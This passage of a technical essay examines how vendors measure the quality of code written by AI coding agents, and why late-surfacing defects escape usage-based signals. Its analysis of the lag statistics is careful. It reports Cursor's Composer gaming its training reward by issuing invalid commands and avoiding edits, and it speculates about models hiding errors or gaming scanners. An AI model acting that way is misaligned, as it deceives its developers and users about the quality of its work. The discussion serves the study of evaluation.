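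Agents write whole changes, so their makers need other signals. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two that Cursor uses. The first, "Keep Rate", is the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after "fixed intervals", though they don't say how long these are. For the second, a language model reads the user's reply and judges whether the user was satisfied. Cursor treats moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success and pasting in an error report as a reliable sign of failure.

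Cursor also trains its own model, Composer, on such reactions. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company gives users a version of the model, turns their responses into rewards and adjusts the model to earn more of them. It then tests and releases the new version. A full cycle takes about five hours. Most interactions are short, so the feedback arrives within an hour of the edit. In one comparison, this training increased the persistence of agent edits by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

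Outsiders can see similar data in SWE-chat, a public collection of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59.4% of the lines the agents wrote reached a commit. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts. A vendor would learn a lot from these objections about failures that show up immediately.

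Usage data misses even some immediate failures. If a developer abandons everything the agent wrote, the session never enters SWE-chat. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 58.6 if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and scored zero.

Some signals, such as merges and reverts, come from the project's own records rather than the coding tool. Cursor reports that in June 2026, 67% of its cloud agents' pull requests from one-turn conversations merged, compared with 59% of those from conversations with twelve or more turns. A change could be reverted years later, but reverts seldom reflect problems that develop slowly. At Google, AI-written changes were reverted slightly less often than others, even though the running costs of AI-heavy code grew faster.

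| Signal | Example | End of the observation window |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts a suggestion | Copilot | The moment of acceptance |
| Accepted suggestion remains | Ziegler and colleagues | 30 seconds to 10 minutes |
| Characters accepted and retained | GitHub | Not stated |
| Share of an agent's changes kept | Heule and Katz | Fixed intervals of unstated length |
| User retries or complains | Jackson and colleagues | Usually within an hour |
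| Agent's lines reach a commit | Baumann and colleagues | The commit |
| Project merges the pull request | Cursor | The merge |
| Later commit reverts the work | Kraishan's study of pull requests | 90 days |

Several of these signals end at or before the merge, when a defect's detection lag is only beginning.

### How many defects surface inside the window

The lags of human-written bugs give a rough idea of what a longer window would catch. In the Linux kernel data, Qu found a median lag of 0.7 years and a mean of 2.1. The exponential curve that fits vulnerability lifetimes does not suit these bugs, because with a mean of 2.1 years it would have a median of about 1.5. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the lag follows the familiar bell shape, can match both numbers:

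$$F(t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{\text{mean}}{m}} = \sqrt{2\ln 3} \approx 1.48$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of eventually found bugs that surface within time $t$, $m$ is the median lag of about 256 days, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For a 30-day window, $\ln(30/256)$ is about −2.14, and dividing by 1.48 gives −1.45. About 7% of the bell curve lies below that point, so about 7% of eventually found bugs would surface within 30 days.

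| Window | Bugs that surface in time | Bugs that surface later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 14 days | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 30 days | 7% | 93% |
| 90 days | 24% | 76% |
| 180 days | 41% | 59% |
| 1 year | 60% | 40% |

The curve fits the data fairly well for long lags. It puts 60% of the bugs within a year and 3.6% beyond ten years, where Qu counted 57% and 4.2%. It is much less accurate for the first day. In a sample of 9,876 bugs fixed in 2025, developers fixed 27 (0.27%) on the day the bugs were introduced, almost thirty times the share given by the curve.

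The kernel example comes from human-written code, and agent-written code may behave differently. The kernel records also omit every fault that a programmer corrected before committing the code. Usage data can catch many of those faults, such as a crash the first time the developer runs the program. The table covers only defects that remained in the committed code.

Other projects find their bugs sooner than the kernel does. *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Cabral, Minku and colleagues, 2019) measured the lags in ten open-source projects. The median ranged from 15 days in Brackets, a code editor, to 416.5 days in Spring-integration, a Java library. A 30-day window would have missed more than a quarter of the known defects in Brackets and more than three-quarters of those in Spring-integration. These figures are rough because the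 introduction dates come from SZZ.

A tool that tracks each change for only 30 days labels a defective change a success if its defect surfaces later. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 merged changes, and 50 of them contain defects that are eventually found. If these defects surface as slowly as kernel bugs, the tool will record about 4 failures and 996 successes, and about 46 of those successes will be wrong. The data would look excellent in a check of overall accuracy because more than 95% of the success labels are right, but 93% of the defective changes have the wrong label.

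The missing failures also make it hard to compare models. If a second model leaves defects in 100 of its 1,000 changes, the tool will record about 7 failures for it and 4 for the first. Chance could easily produce that gap but would hardly ever produce a gap of 100 to 50. If the second model's defects are subtler and only 3% surface within a month, the tool will record 3 failures for it and wrongly rate it as the better model.

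### Why the user's behaviour leaves no trace

A longer window wouldn't help detect the invoice defect, at least if the tool collects data only on the developer and the code. The developer had a working download button and moved on to the next task, which Cursor's method would count as a strong sign of success. The customer who discovered the flaw and the people whose invoices strangers could read had never used the coding tool.

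The repair doesn't show up as a failure in usage data either, because it only adds a line and leaves all of the agent's code in place. If the developer asked an agent to write the missing check, the tool would probably record the request as a new, successful task. A vendor could then count two successes, one for the flawed code and one for the repair.

Developers can also be satisfied because they didn't look closely. SWE-chat, by Baumann and colleagues, offers some evidence of this. They separated "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, from collaborative ones, in which the developer wrote a larger share, and ran Semgrep, a static analysis program, on the files before and after each commit.

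| | Vibe coding | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's lines that reached the commit | 65.0% | 55.9% |
| New security findings per 1,000 added lines | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Users kept more of the agent's code in the vibe coding sessions, even though those sessions had three times as many security findings. A vendor that judged sessions by how much code users kept would therefore rate the vibe coding sessions higher. The researchers note that users may have kept more code because it suited their needs better or because they examined it less.

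The size of the security gap is uncertain because a few very large commits with little security-relevant code may have lowered the rates in the other groups. Vibe coding made up 41% of sessions, but the rate of 0.13 for all commits together implies that it contributed only a small part of the added lines.

### What a model learns from early approval

If the developer likes the invoice code equally with and without the ownership check, a reward assigned within an hour will be the same for both versions, so training on it won't teach the model to add the check. Training could even teach the model to leave the check out if adding it takes longer or leads the agent to ask a question that annoys the developer.

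The training of Cursor's model Composer shows how a model can adapt to gaps in its feedback. At first, Cursor discarded any training example in which the model had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

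Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the judges are real people trying to get work done. Each attempt, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report". That is plausible for problems that users notice within the hour. But if a model learned to return a believable value wherever the code should report an error, users would complain less, and the reward would rise until somebody discovered the wrong numbers months later. Cursor's published results don't test for this. More than half of the defects that Patel, Liu and colleagues collected produced a wrong result without an error message, so the opportunity exists.

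### Waiting before calling a change a success

Researchers who build defect-predicting software have worked on the same problem for years. Just-in-time defect prediction estimates the risk that a change will cause a bug at the moment a developer commits it. The software learns from past changes labelled "defective" or "clean", but those labels arrive late, and the delay is known as verification latency. Cabral and colleagues handle it as follows:

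1. Label a change defective as soon as somebody traces a defect to it.
2. Label it clean only if a set waiting time has passed without a defect.
3. If a defect turns up after that, correct the label and train on the change again.

They recommend waiting 90 days as a compromise. A longer wait produces fewer false "clean" labels, but the labels then describe an older state of the project, with different code and perhaps different developers. Cabral and colleagues cite a study in which predictors lost significant accuracy after a year. Cabral and Minku, in *Towards Reliable Online Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction*, warn that late labels can make it harder for a predictor to keep up with changes in the project. If the lags were like the kernel's, 76% of the defective changes would still be labelled clean after 90 days, so the correction in the third step would matter a great deal.

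A coding tool should record a failure at once and mark other changes "unknown" until the waiting time is over. One version of the software that Cabral and colleagues tested held back known defects until the waiting time was over and assumed that the proportion of defective changes never varied. Its recall of defective changes was up to 99.8% lower than that of a version without these two restrictions.

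How long to wait also depends on what the labels are for. Song, Minku and Yao (2023), in *On the Validity of Retrospective Predictive Performance Evaluation Procedures*, distinguish monitoring a predictor during a project from testing it afterwards on the project's history. In earlier work on monitoring, two of them found that the waiting time strongly affected whether the performance estimates were right. Shorter waits were usually better despite the extra false labels, because estimates made after a longer wait reflected how the predictor used to perform.

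In tests on past data from 13 projects, the waiting time hardly mattered. The estimates were always within 3% of the true performance, and a wait of only 15 days gave valid results. This is because the wait sets only the minimum age of a change in such tests. Most changes in a long history are much older, so people have had years to find their defects. A company judging an agent released last month has no such history, so it faces the harder task of monitoring.

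Agents also change much faster than software projects. At one new version every five hours, Cursor could release more than 1,200 versions of Composer in 0.7 years, the median lag of a kernel bug. Cursor wants to train each version on data from that same version, because older data makes training harder and less reliable. A defect that takes eight months to surface is therefore of little use as a reward signal.

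A defect that surfaces late can still be useful as a test, like those that Patel, Liu and colleagues collected. A vendor could add each new late defect to a similar collection, whichever version of its agent caused it.

People can also label changes before a defect surfaces. Song, Minku and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, propose that developers inspect the changes that are more likely to cause defects, so that those changes are labeled sooner. But an inspector can miss a rare trigger just as the original reviewer did, and the changes that looked safe get no early inspection.

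### Linking a later fix to the original session

A longer window is useful only if the tool records the right events. Measuring retention for three years would still miss the invoice flaw. The vendor needs to learn about bug fixes, security notices and failures in operation, and trace each one to the commit and the session in which the agent wrote the faulty code.

SWE-chat shows that session logs can be kept with the code they produced. Its sessions come from Entire.io, a tool that stores each session on a separate branch of the project's repository, links it to the resulting commits, and records which lines came from the agent and which from a person. The log lasts as long as the project keeps the branch, whereas a log on a vendor's server may be gone before a late defect appears.

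The link between a session and a commit is often ambiguous, because a session can produce several commits and several sessions can contribute to one. Baumann and colleagues could match a session clearly to its committed lines in only 47.7% of cases. A person investigating a single serious defect could read all the candidate sessions, but an automatic system would have to discard more than half of the data or accept some wrong matches.

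Researchers could try this now with existing data. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier release of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions that developers had logged with another tool, SpecStory, and saved in public repositories. The oldest sessions date from September 2024, so many of the late defects in their code should have surfaced by now. Researchers could search the same repositories for later fixes and trace the defects back to the conversations. The sample would favour developers who publish their logs, and they may be unusually careful.

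When a company uses a coding agent, the vendor may have the session logs, but the customer usually has the records of bugs, repairs and the cost of any damage. The vendor needs those records to trace a defect to the session that produced it. A customer that keeps its own session logs can do this without the vendor, and it has more reason to, because it bears the cost.

### Early indicators

An early indicator is something measurable when code is merged that predicts later problems, such as a warning from a scanner. It is especially useful because nobody has to trigger the defect. A bug in the kernel's network filtering code stayed hidden for 19 years because it appeared only under unusual conditions. A developer had to run a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes to reproduce it. Yet the faulty commit, from 2006, contained a visible clue. The code counts how many parts of the program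 are using an object, and the commit removed a line that lowered the count but kept one that raised it.

Qu built VulnBERT to find such clues. It combines a language model trained on code with 51 hand-written checks, including one for unbalanced counts. After training on data up to 2023, it caught 92.2% of the faulty commits in a test set from 2024 and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the safe ones. It also gave the 2006 commit a risk of 72%, though its training data may have included that commit.

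The published precision of 98.7% would be lower in daily use. Together with the other two figures, it implies that about half of the test commits were faulty. If only 50 of every 1,000 commits were faulty, the program would catch 46 of them and raise about 11 false alarms, for a precision of about 80%. That would still be very good for a reviewer deciding where to look first. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) argues that reviewers need more than a yes-or-no prediction and would benefit from knowing which changes are most at risk, where the flaw is and why.

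The test is a weaker measure of how well the program detects late defects. Qu collected the data in January 2026, so a commit from 2024 could count as faulty only if somebody found its bug within about two years. On the fitted curve, at least 24% of the bugs that people eventually find take longer than that. Any commit in the test set with such a bug counted as safe, so flagging it would have lowered the program's score. Qu also notes that the program was trained on bugs that people have found, that nobody has tested it beyond the kernel, and that it can't detect logic errors with no visible sign in the code. The missing ownership check in the invoice code is a logic error of this kind.

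The indicators that researchers have studied in agent-written code are no better established as predictors of late defects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues linked the number of commits in a pull request to later fixes, but only within 30 days. Xia and Miller's results don't show whether the changes with scanner warnings were the ones that later needed fixing. The link that He, Miller and colleagues found between complexity and slower development doesn't show that complexity predicts hidden faults.

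To test directly whether scanner warnings predict late defects, researchers could take agent-written changes merged at least two years ago and run the scanners on the code as it stood on the day of the merge. They would exclude every change with a defect that surfaced in the first 90 days, then compare how often the remaining changes with and without warnings later needed a fix. If changes with warnings needed fixes more often, the warnings would help predict defects that a 90-day window misses.

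Even a good indicator may stop working once it becomes a training target. Jackson and colleagues mention that a model can split code into artificially small functions to improve its score on a complexity measure. When GitHub rewarded an early version of its completion model for being helpful, the model produced longer suggestions padded with comments. A model trained to avoid scanner warnings could learn to write dangerous code that the scanner misses. A vendor could guard against this by training with one scanner and evaluating with another, and by comparing both scanners' results with the defects that eventually surface.

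## Counting defects that have not surfaced yet

The invoice flaw entered the shared code on 3 March, and nobody noticed it until 20 November. A researcher who collected all known defects in October would have missed it and might have concluded that the agent had done well. This omission of defects that are still hidden is called right truncation.

### How growth hides defects

The gap is largest in code that is growing fast, because most of that code is recent. Suppose that the amount of new code grows at a steady exponential rate $g$, that the number of defects per line never changes, and that people find each defect at a constant rate $\lambda$. For every defect that enters the code today, $e^{-ga}$ entered it on a day $a$ years ago, and people have since found a share $1-e^{-\lambda a}$ of those. Adding up all ages gives the share of defects found so far:

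$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-ga}\left(1-e^{-\lambda a}\right)da}{\int_0^\infty e^{-ga}\,da} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+g}$$

The known defects also look as if they surfaced faster than defects really do. A defect with a lag of $x$ years can be in the data only if its code is at least $x$ years old, and only a share $e^{-gx}$ of the code is that old. The number of known defects with lag $x$ is therefore proportional to

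$$\lambda e^{-\lambda x}\times e^{-gx} = \lambda e^{-(\lambda+g)x}$$

This is an exponential curve with a mean of $1/(\lambda+g)$ instead of $1/\lambda$.

If the true mean lag is 2.1 years, as in the Linux kernel data, and the amount of code doubles every six months, then $\lambda = 1/2.1 \approx 0.48$ a year and $g = \ln 2/0.5 \approx 1.39$ a year, so $\lambda + g \approx 1.86$. People have found $0.48/1.86$, or about 26%, of the defects. Those defects took an average of $1/1.86$ years, or 6.4 months, to surface, compared with a true average of 25 months.

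| Code doubles every | Defects found so far | Mean lag of the known defects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15% | 3.7 months |
| 6 months | 26% | 6.4 months |
| 1 year | 41% | 10 months |
| 2 years | 58% | 15 months |
| 5 years | 77% | 20 months |

Six months is a plausible doubling time for agent code. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits from its first eight months and 886,122 from the next five, which implies a doubling time of roughly ten months. Growth was much faster in projects that used any agent between December 2025 and April 2026, where the agents' share of commits rose from 1.6% to 6.7% in three months. The formula also assumes long-running growth. With only two years of history, the share found at a six-month doubling time falls from 26% to 23%.

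A constant $\lambda$ suits vulnerabilities better than ordinary bugs, whose lags have a long tail. For any distribution of lags $x$, the share of defects found so far is the average of $e^{-gx}$ over all the defects. With the lognormal curve fitted to the kernel bugs and a six-month doubling time, that share is about 40%, higher than with a constant $\lambda$. But the mean lag of the defects found so far is only 4.5 months, even further from the true mean of 25 months, because the 60% not yet found include nearly all of the slow ones.

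### Comparing code of the same age

Suppose that the amount of human code doubles every five years and the amount of agent code every six months, and that both have the same number of defects per line, with the same lags before they surface. People will have found 77% of the defects in the human code and 26% of those in the agent code. A count of known defects per line would make the human code look three times as faulty as the agent code.

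Age distorts survival figures in the same way. Xia and Miller report that 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines were still unchanged when their study ended. But they found no reliable difference between agent and human lines in the hazard ratio, which compares lines of the same age. The ratio also adjusts for the repository and the kind of file, so age may explain only part of why the two results differ.

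Xia and Miller are unusual in checking the problem directly. Because the agent lines were younger, they repeated the analysis for August 2025 to May 2026, when both groups were well represented. The gap between agent and human survival after 90, 180 and 270 days had about the same size and direction as before. However, the check covered changes of every kind, not just bug fixes.

Takerngsaksiri et al. and Mao et al. matched ages more simply, by following all code for the same length of time, but only Takerngsaksiri et al. compared agents with people in the same period. The survival analyses by Rahman et al. compare lines at equal ages by design.

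Khosravani and Mockus do not adjust their census ratios this way, although a commit from last week has had little time to need a fix. With the growth rates in the example above, age alone would give an agent with a small share of commits a ratio of about 0.33, which is also Claude Code's ratio. The real effect is probably smaller, because the method uses only the last commit before each fix, which is usually recent. The Vibe Security Radar's case counts are not adjusted for age either.

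### Do newer kernel bugs really surface sooner?

In the kernel data, the share of bugs found within a year is much higher for bugs introduced in recent years than in early years. Qu calls this share "the fairer comparison", but it is based only on the bugs found so far. A bug introduced in 2022 that won't surface until 2030 is missing from the total.

We can estimate how much this matters by assuming that nothing has improved. Suppose that kernel bugs have always followed the lognormal curve, and that $F(t)$ is the share that surface within $t$ years. A bug from mid-2022 had about 3.5 years to surface before Qu collected the data in January 2026. Among the known bugs from that year, the share found within one year should then be

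$$\frac{F(1)}{F(3.5)} = \frac{0.595}{0.861} \approx 69\%$$

The next table makes the same calculation for the other years that Qu lists.

| Year introduced | Found within a year: Qu's data | Found within a year: if lags never changed | Mean lifetime: Qu's data | Mean lifetime: if lags never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0% | 61% | 9.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 2014 | 31% | 61% | 3.9 years | 1.4 years |
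| 2018 | 54% | 63% | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 2022 | 69% | 69% | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |

Truncation would produce both figures for 2022 even if nothing had improved. It would not produce the figures for 2010 and 2014, years for which the data contain far too few quick fixes. Qu has 1,033 bugs from 2010 and 11,090 from 2022, although the older ones have had twelve more years to surface. This fits the explanation that developers seldom used the `Fixes:` tag in the early years. The apparent speed-up is therefore partly due to quick fixes missing from the early years and slow fixes missing from the recent ones.

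This doesn't show that discovery has stayed equally slow. The curve comes from the same incomplete records, and Qu credits advances such as Syzkaller, a program released in 2015 that feeds the kernel large numbers of unusual inputs. A better test would use only years when the tag was already routine, count only the bugs fixed within three years of their introduction, and compare how many of those were fixed in the first year.

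Qu's comparison of different parts of the kernel is better evidence that searching harder finds bugs sooner. Graphics bugs lasted 1.4 years on average, while bugs in the drivers for CAN bus, a network used in cars, lasted 4.2 years. Qu attributes the difference to automated testing, which covers graphics well and niche protocols poorly. Even in this comparison, bugs in a fast-growing part of the kernel will seem to be found sooner than they are.

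### Three reasons for a rising count

The radar's monthly count of flaws from AI coding tools rose almost sixfold between January and March 2026. Any such count is the product of four quantities:

$$\text{known agent flaws} = V \times d \times p \times \ell$$

Here $V$ is the amount of code agents have written, $d$ is the number of flaws per line, $p$ is the share of flaws people have found, and $\ell$ is the share of those that researchers can attribute to an agent. Only $d$ measures the quality of the code. The count can rise because agents write more, because researchers get better at recognising their work, or because more people are searching, even if $d$ stays the same or falls.

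These causes leave different marks elsewhere in the data:

| What increased | Known flaws per agent line, at equal age | Flaws attributed to people | Typical age of newly found flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent code | Same | Same | Lower |
| Recognition of agent code | Higher | Lower | Same |
| Searching | Higher | Higher | Higher at first |
| Flaws per agent line | Higher | Same | About the same |

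Researchers can rule out better labelling by applying today's detection rules to the old advisories too and recounting. They can check for increased searching by tracking known flaws per line in human code of the same age in the same projects. If that rate doubles too, the agents are not the reason.

Total vulnerability counts have risen steeply, and agent code accounts for little of the attributed total. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) gives the use of AI to search for vulnerabilities as the main cause of the rise. FIRST also mentions the growth of software, the first serious examination of some open-source projects, and organisations adding old flaws to their catalogues, which raises the count without any new discoveries.

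### How AI changed the search in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws, and gave about 50 organisations access to it through Project Glasswing. Хакер's *Исследователи пытаются понять, сколько уязвимостей обнаружила Claude Mythos* (2026) lists three of the first flaws the model found: one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, one in FreeBSD for 17, and one in the video software FFmpeg for 16. People wrote all three long before coding agents existed.

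Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reports that in February FIRST expected about 59,000 new CVEs in 2026, though it considered 100,000 possible. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the total passed 100,000 on 13 November, as counted by VulnCheck, a security company. It also gives a second count of 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to the use of AI to search for vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with only 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total.

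Individual products show the same jump. In July, Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws, compared with 309 in the same update a year earlier, and an update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433, compared with 11. According to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), Google found 401 of the 433 itself. Chrome can't have become forty times as faulty in a year, so most of that rise must come from changes in the search for flaws.

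Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, which quotes him, warns against instinctively blaming AI-written code, since companies used AI to find the flaws. That warning is right about decades-old software but less certain for Anthropic's much younger systems, because Amodei's figure doesn't separate agent code from human code.

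Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those that Anthropic's model rated high or critical, and 90.6% were real. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, but only 75 had been patched, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

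By 2 November, findings had reached 37,966. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that about 5,100 confirmed flaws had reached the maintainers, and that Anthropic's public register marked 217 of them (about 4%) as fixed. At the end of the month, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws. The register may have been out of date, since Anthropic had said in May that the register probably misses patches that projects release without a notice. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

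The reports also take time to check. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. He judged that 19 of them were not vulnerabilities. Software users also have more work. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

This backlog inflates measured lags, because most studies use the date of the fix as the date of discovery. If a model finds a flaw after one month and the patch takes another eight, the study will record a lag of nine months. Discovery could therefore get faster for some time before the data show it.

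More searching for defects also makes comparisons between agent and human code of the same age less reliable. People and older tools searched human code from 2023 during its first year, while the new models search agent code from 2026 from the start. The agent code will seem to have more defects at the same age, even if it doesn't. A fair comparison therefore needs agent and human code merged in the same months, as in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues and the check by Xia and Miller.

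### Scanning merged code again

A model released next year can look for defects in code that an agent merges today. Mozilla's experience suggests this is worthwhile. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities for version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 for version 148. Most of the code was presumably the same in both versions. The newer model may not account for the whole increase, since Mozilla's engineers also built software to direct the search.

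Anthropic now offers such repeated scans free to important open-source projects through a service called OSS Scanner. It also expects different models to increasingly find the same flaws, so from January 2027 it will publish serious ones 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Shorter deadlines give maintainers a reason to fix flaws sooner, but also expose users if maintainers can't fix them in time.

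Nobody seems to have measured whether repeated scans shorten the lag in agent code specifically, but an invented example illustrates the likely effect. Suppose scanners can recognise 60% of a project's defects, the project runs a scan every three months, and each scan finds half of the recognisable defects that remain. A recognisable defect waits 1.5 months on average for its first scan and 4.5 months until a scan finds it. If the other 40% still take 25 months, the mean lag for all defects falls from 25 months to about 13. If each scan found every recognisable defect, the mean would still be about 11 months. Beyond a certain point, widening the range of defects that scanners recognise helps more than running them more often.

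Several kinds of defect are likely to remain in that 40%. The *PROBE* comparison with maintainers' fixes showed that agents rarely find bugs that appear only in a particular environment. A security scan won't report a wrong but plausible total or a slow database query, and it can easily overlook a missing request limit. A model checking the code may also miss the same defects as the agent that wrote it, especially if both come from the same company. Many small, single-purpose applications that agents write never get a scan or an entry in a vulnerability catalogue.

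Models may find some long-hidden defects more easily than earlier tools. Race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of simultaneous operations, lasted 5.1 years on average in Qu's kernel data. Ordinary tests can detect a race only if it happens during the test, but a model can reason about it from the code. Models can also search for flaws that arise from combinations of settings. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a review of 25 projects in which Claude listed more than 17,000 configuration options. The review found a 21-year-old flaw in which a setting that should only have delayed an identity check switched it off entirely, even when another setting required the check.

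### Correcting for the delay

The simplest correction is to group changes by the month they were merged and compare every group at the same age. For example, a study might measure the share of changes that had a known defect 90 days after merging, leaving out changes that are not yet 90 days old. This requires no assumption about how long defects stay hidden, but it misses defects that take longer than 90 days to surface.

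Epidemiologists face a similar problem when doctors report cases of a disease weeks or months late, so recent cases always seem to be declining. They estimate the number of missing reports from the delays in earlier periods. The invented figures below illustrate the method for defects in agent code, counted at the end of 2026. Each entry is the total number of defects found by the time shown, measured from the end of the half-year.

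| Code merged in | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 20 | 30 | 36 |
| Second half of 2025 | 40 | 60 | ? |
| First half of 2026 | 80 | ? | ? |

1. Calculate how much the totals grew between 6 and 12 months, using the groups old enough to show it. They grew from 60 to 90, a factor of 1.5.
2. Do the same for 12 to 18 months. The only complete group grew from 30 to 36, a factor of 1.2.
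3. Apply the factors to the newer groups. The second half of 2025 should reach 60 × 1.2 = 72 defects after 18 months, and the first half of 2026 should reach 80 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 144.

The estimated total is 36 + 72 + 144 = 252, compared with the 176 defects known so far. It covers only defects that surface within 18 months, since no group is older than that. Estimating the eventual total requires assuming a lag curve from elsewhere. If the lags in agent code follow the kernel's lognormal curve, 70% of the defects surface within 18 months, and the eventual total is about 360.

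The method also assumes that people search equally hard for defects in every period. Suppose that a new model scanned all of the code in the second half of 2026 and doubled the number of defects found in those six months. The newest group would then have 80 known defects instead of 40, and researchers using the method would wrongly conclude that its code was worse. When testing for a disease suddenly expands, epidemiologists add a term for the calendar period to their models, and defect researchers could do the same. Human code merged in the same months would help them estimate that term.

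Solving the growth formula for the true lag, instead of using the table, is too sensitive to error when the introduction dates are uncertain. If the known defects have a mean lag of $m$ years, then $\lambda = 1/m - g$. With code that doubles every six months, an observed mean of 6 months implies a true mean of 1.6 years, but an observed mean of 7 months implies 3.0 years, so an error of one month nearly doubles the estimate.

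Another approach, which biologists use to count wild animals, relies on the overlap between two independent searches instead of on dates. Suppose one model finds 60 real defects in a program, and a second model, working independently, finds 50, including 30 that the first also found. The second model found half of the defects that the first did. If it also found half of all the defects, the program has 100, and 20 are still hidden. The estimate will be too low if both models overlook the same kinds of defect, because their findings will overlap too much. The 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's register can't replace such an experiment, because they don't come from two separate scans of the same code.
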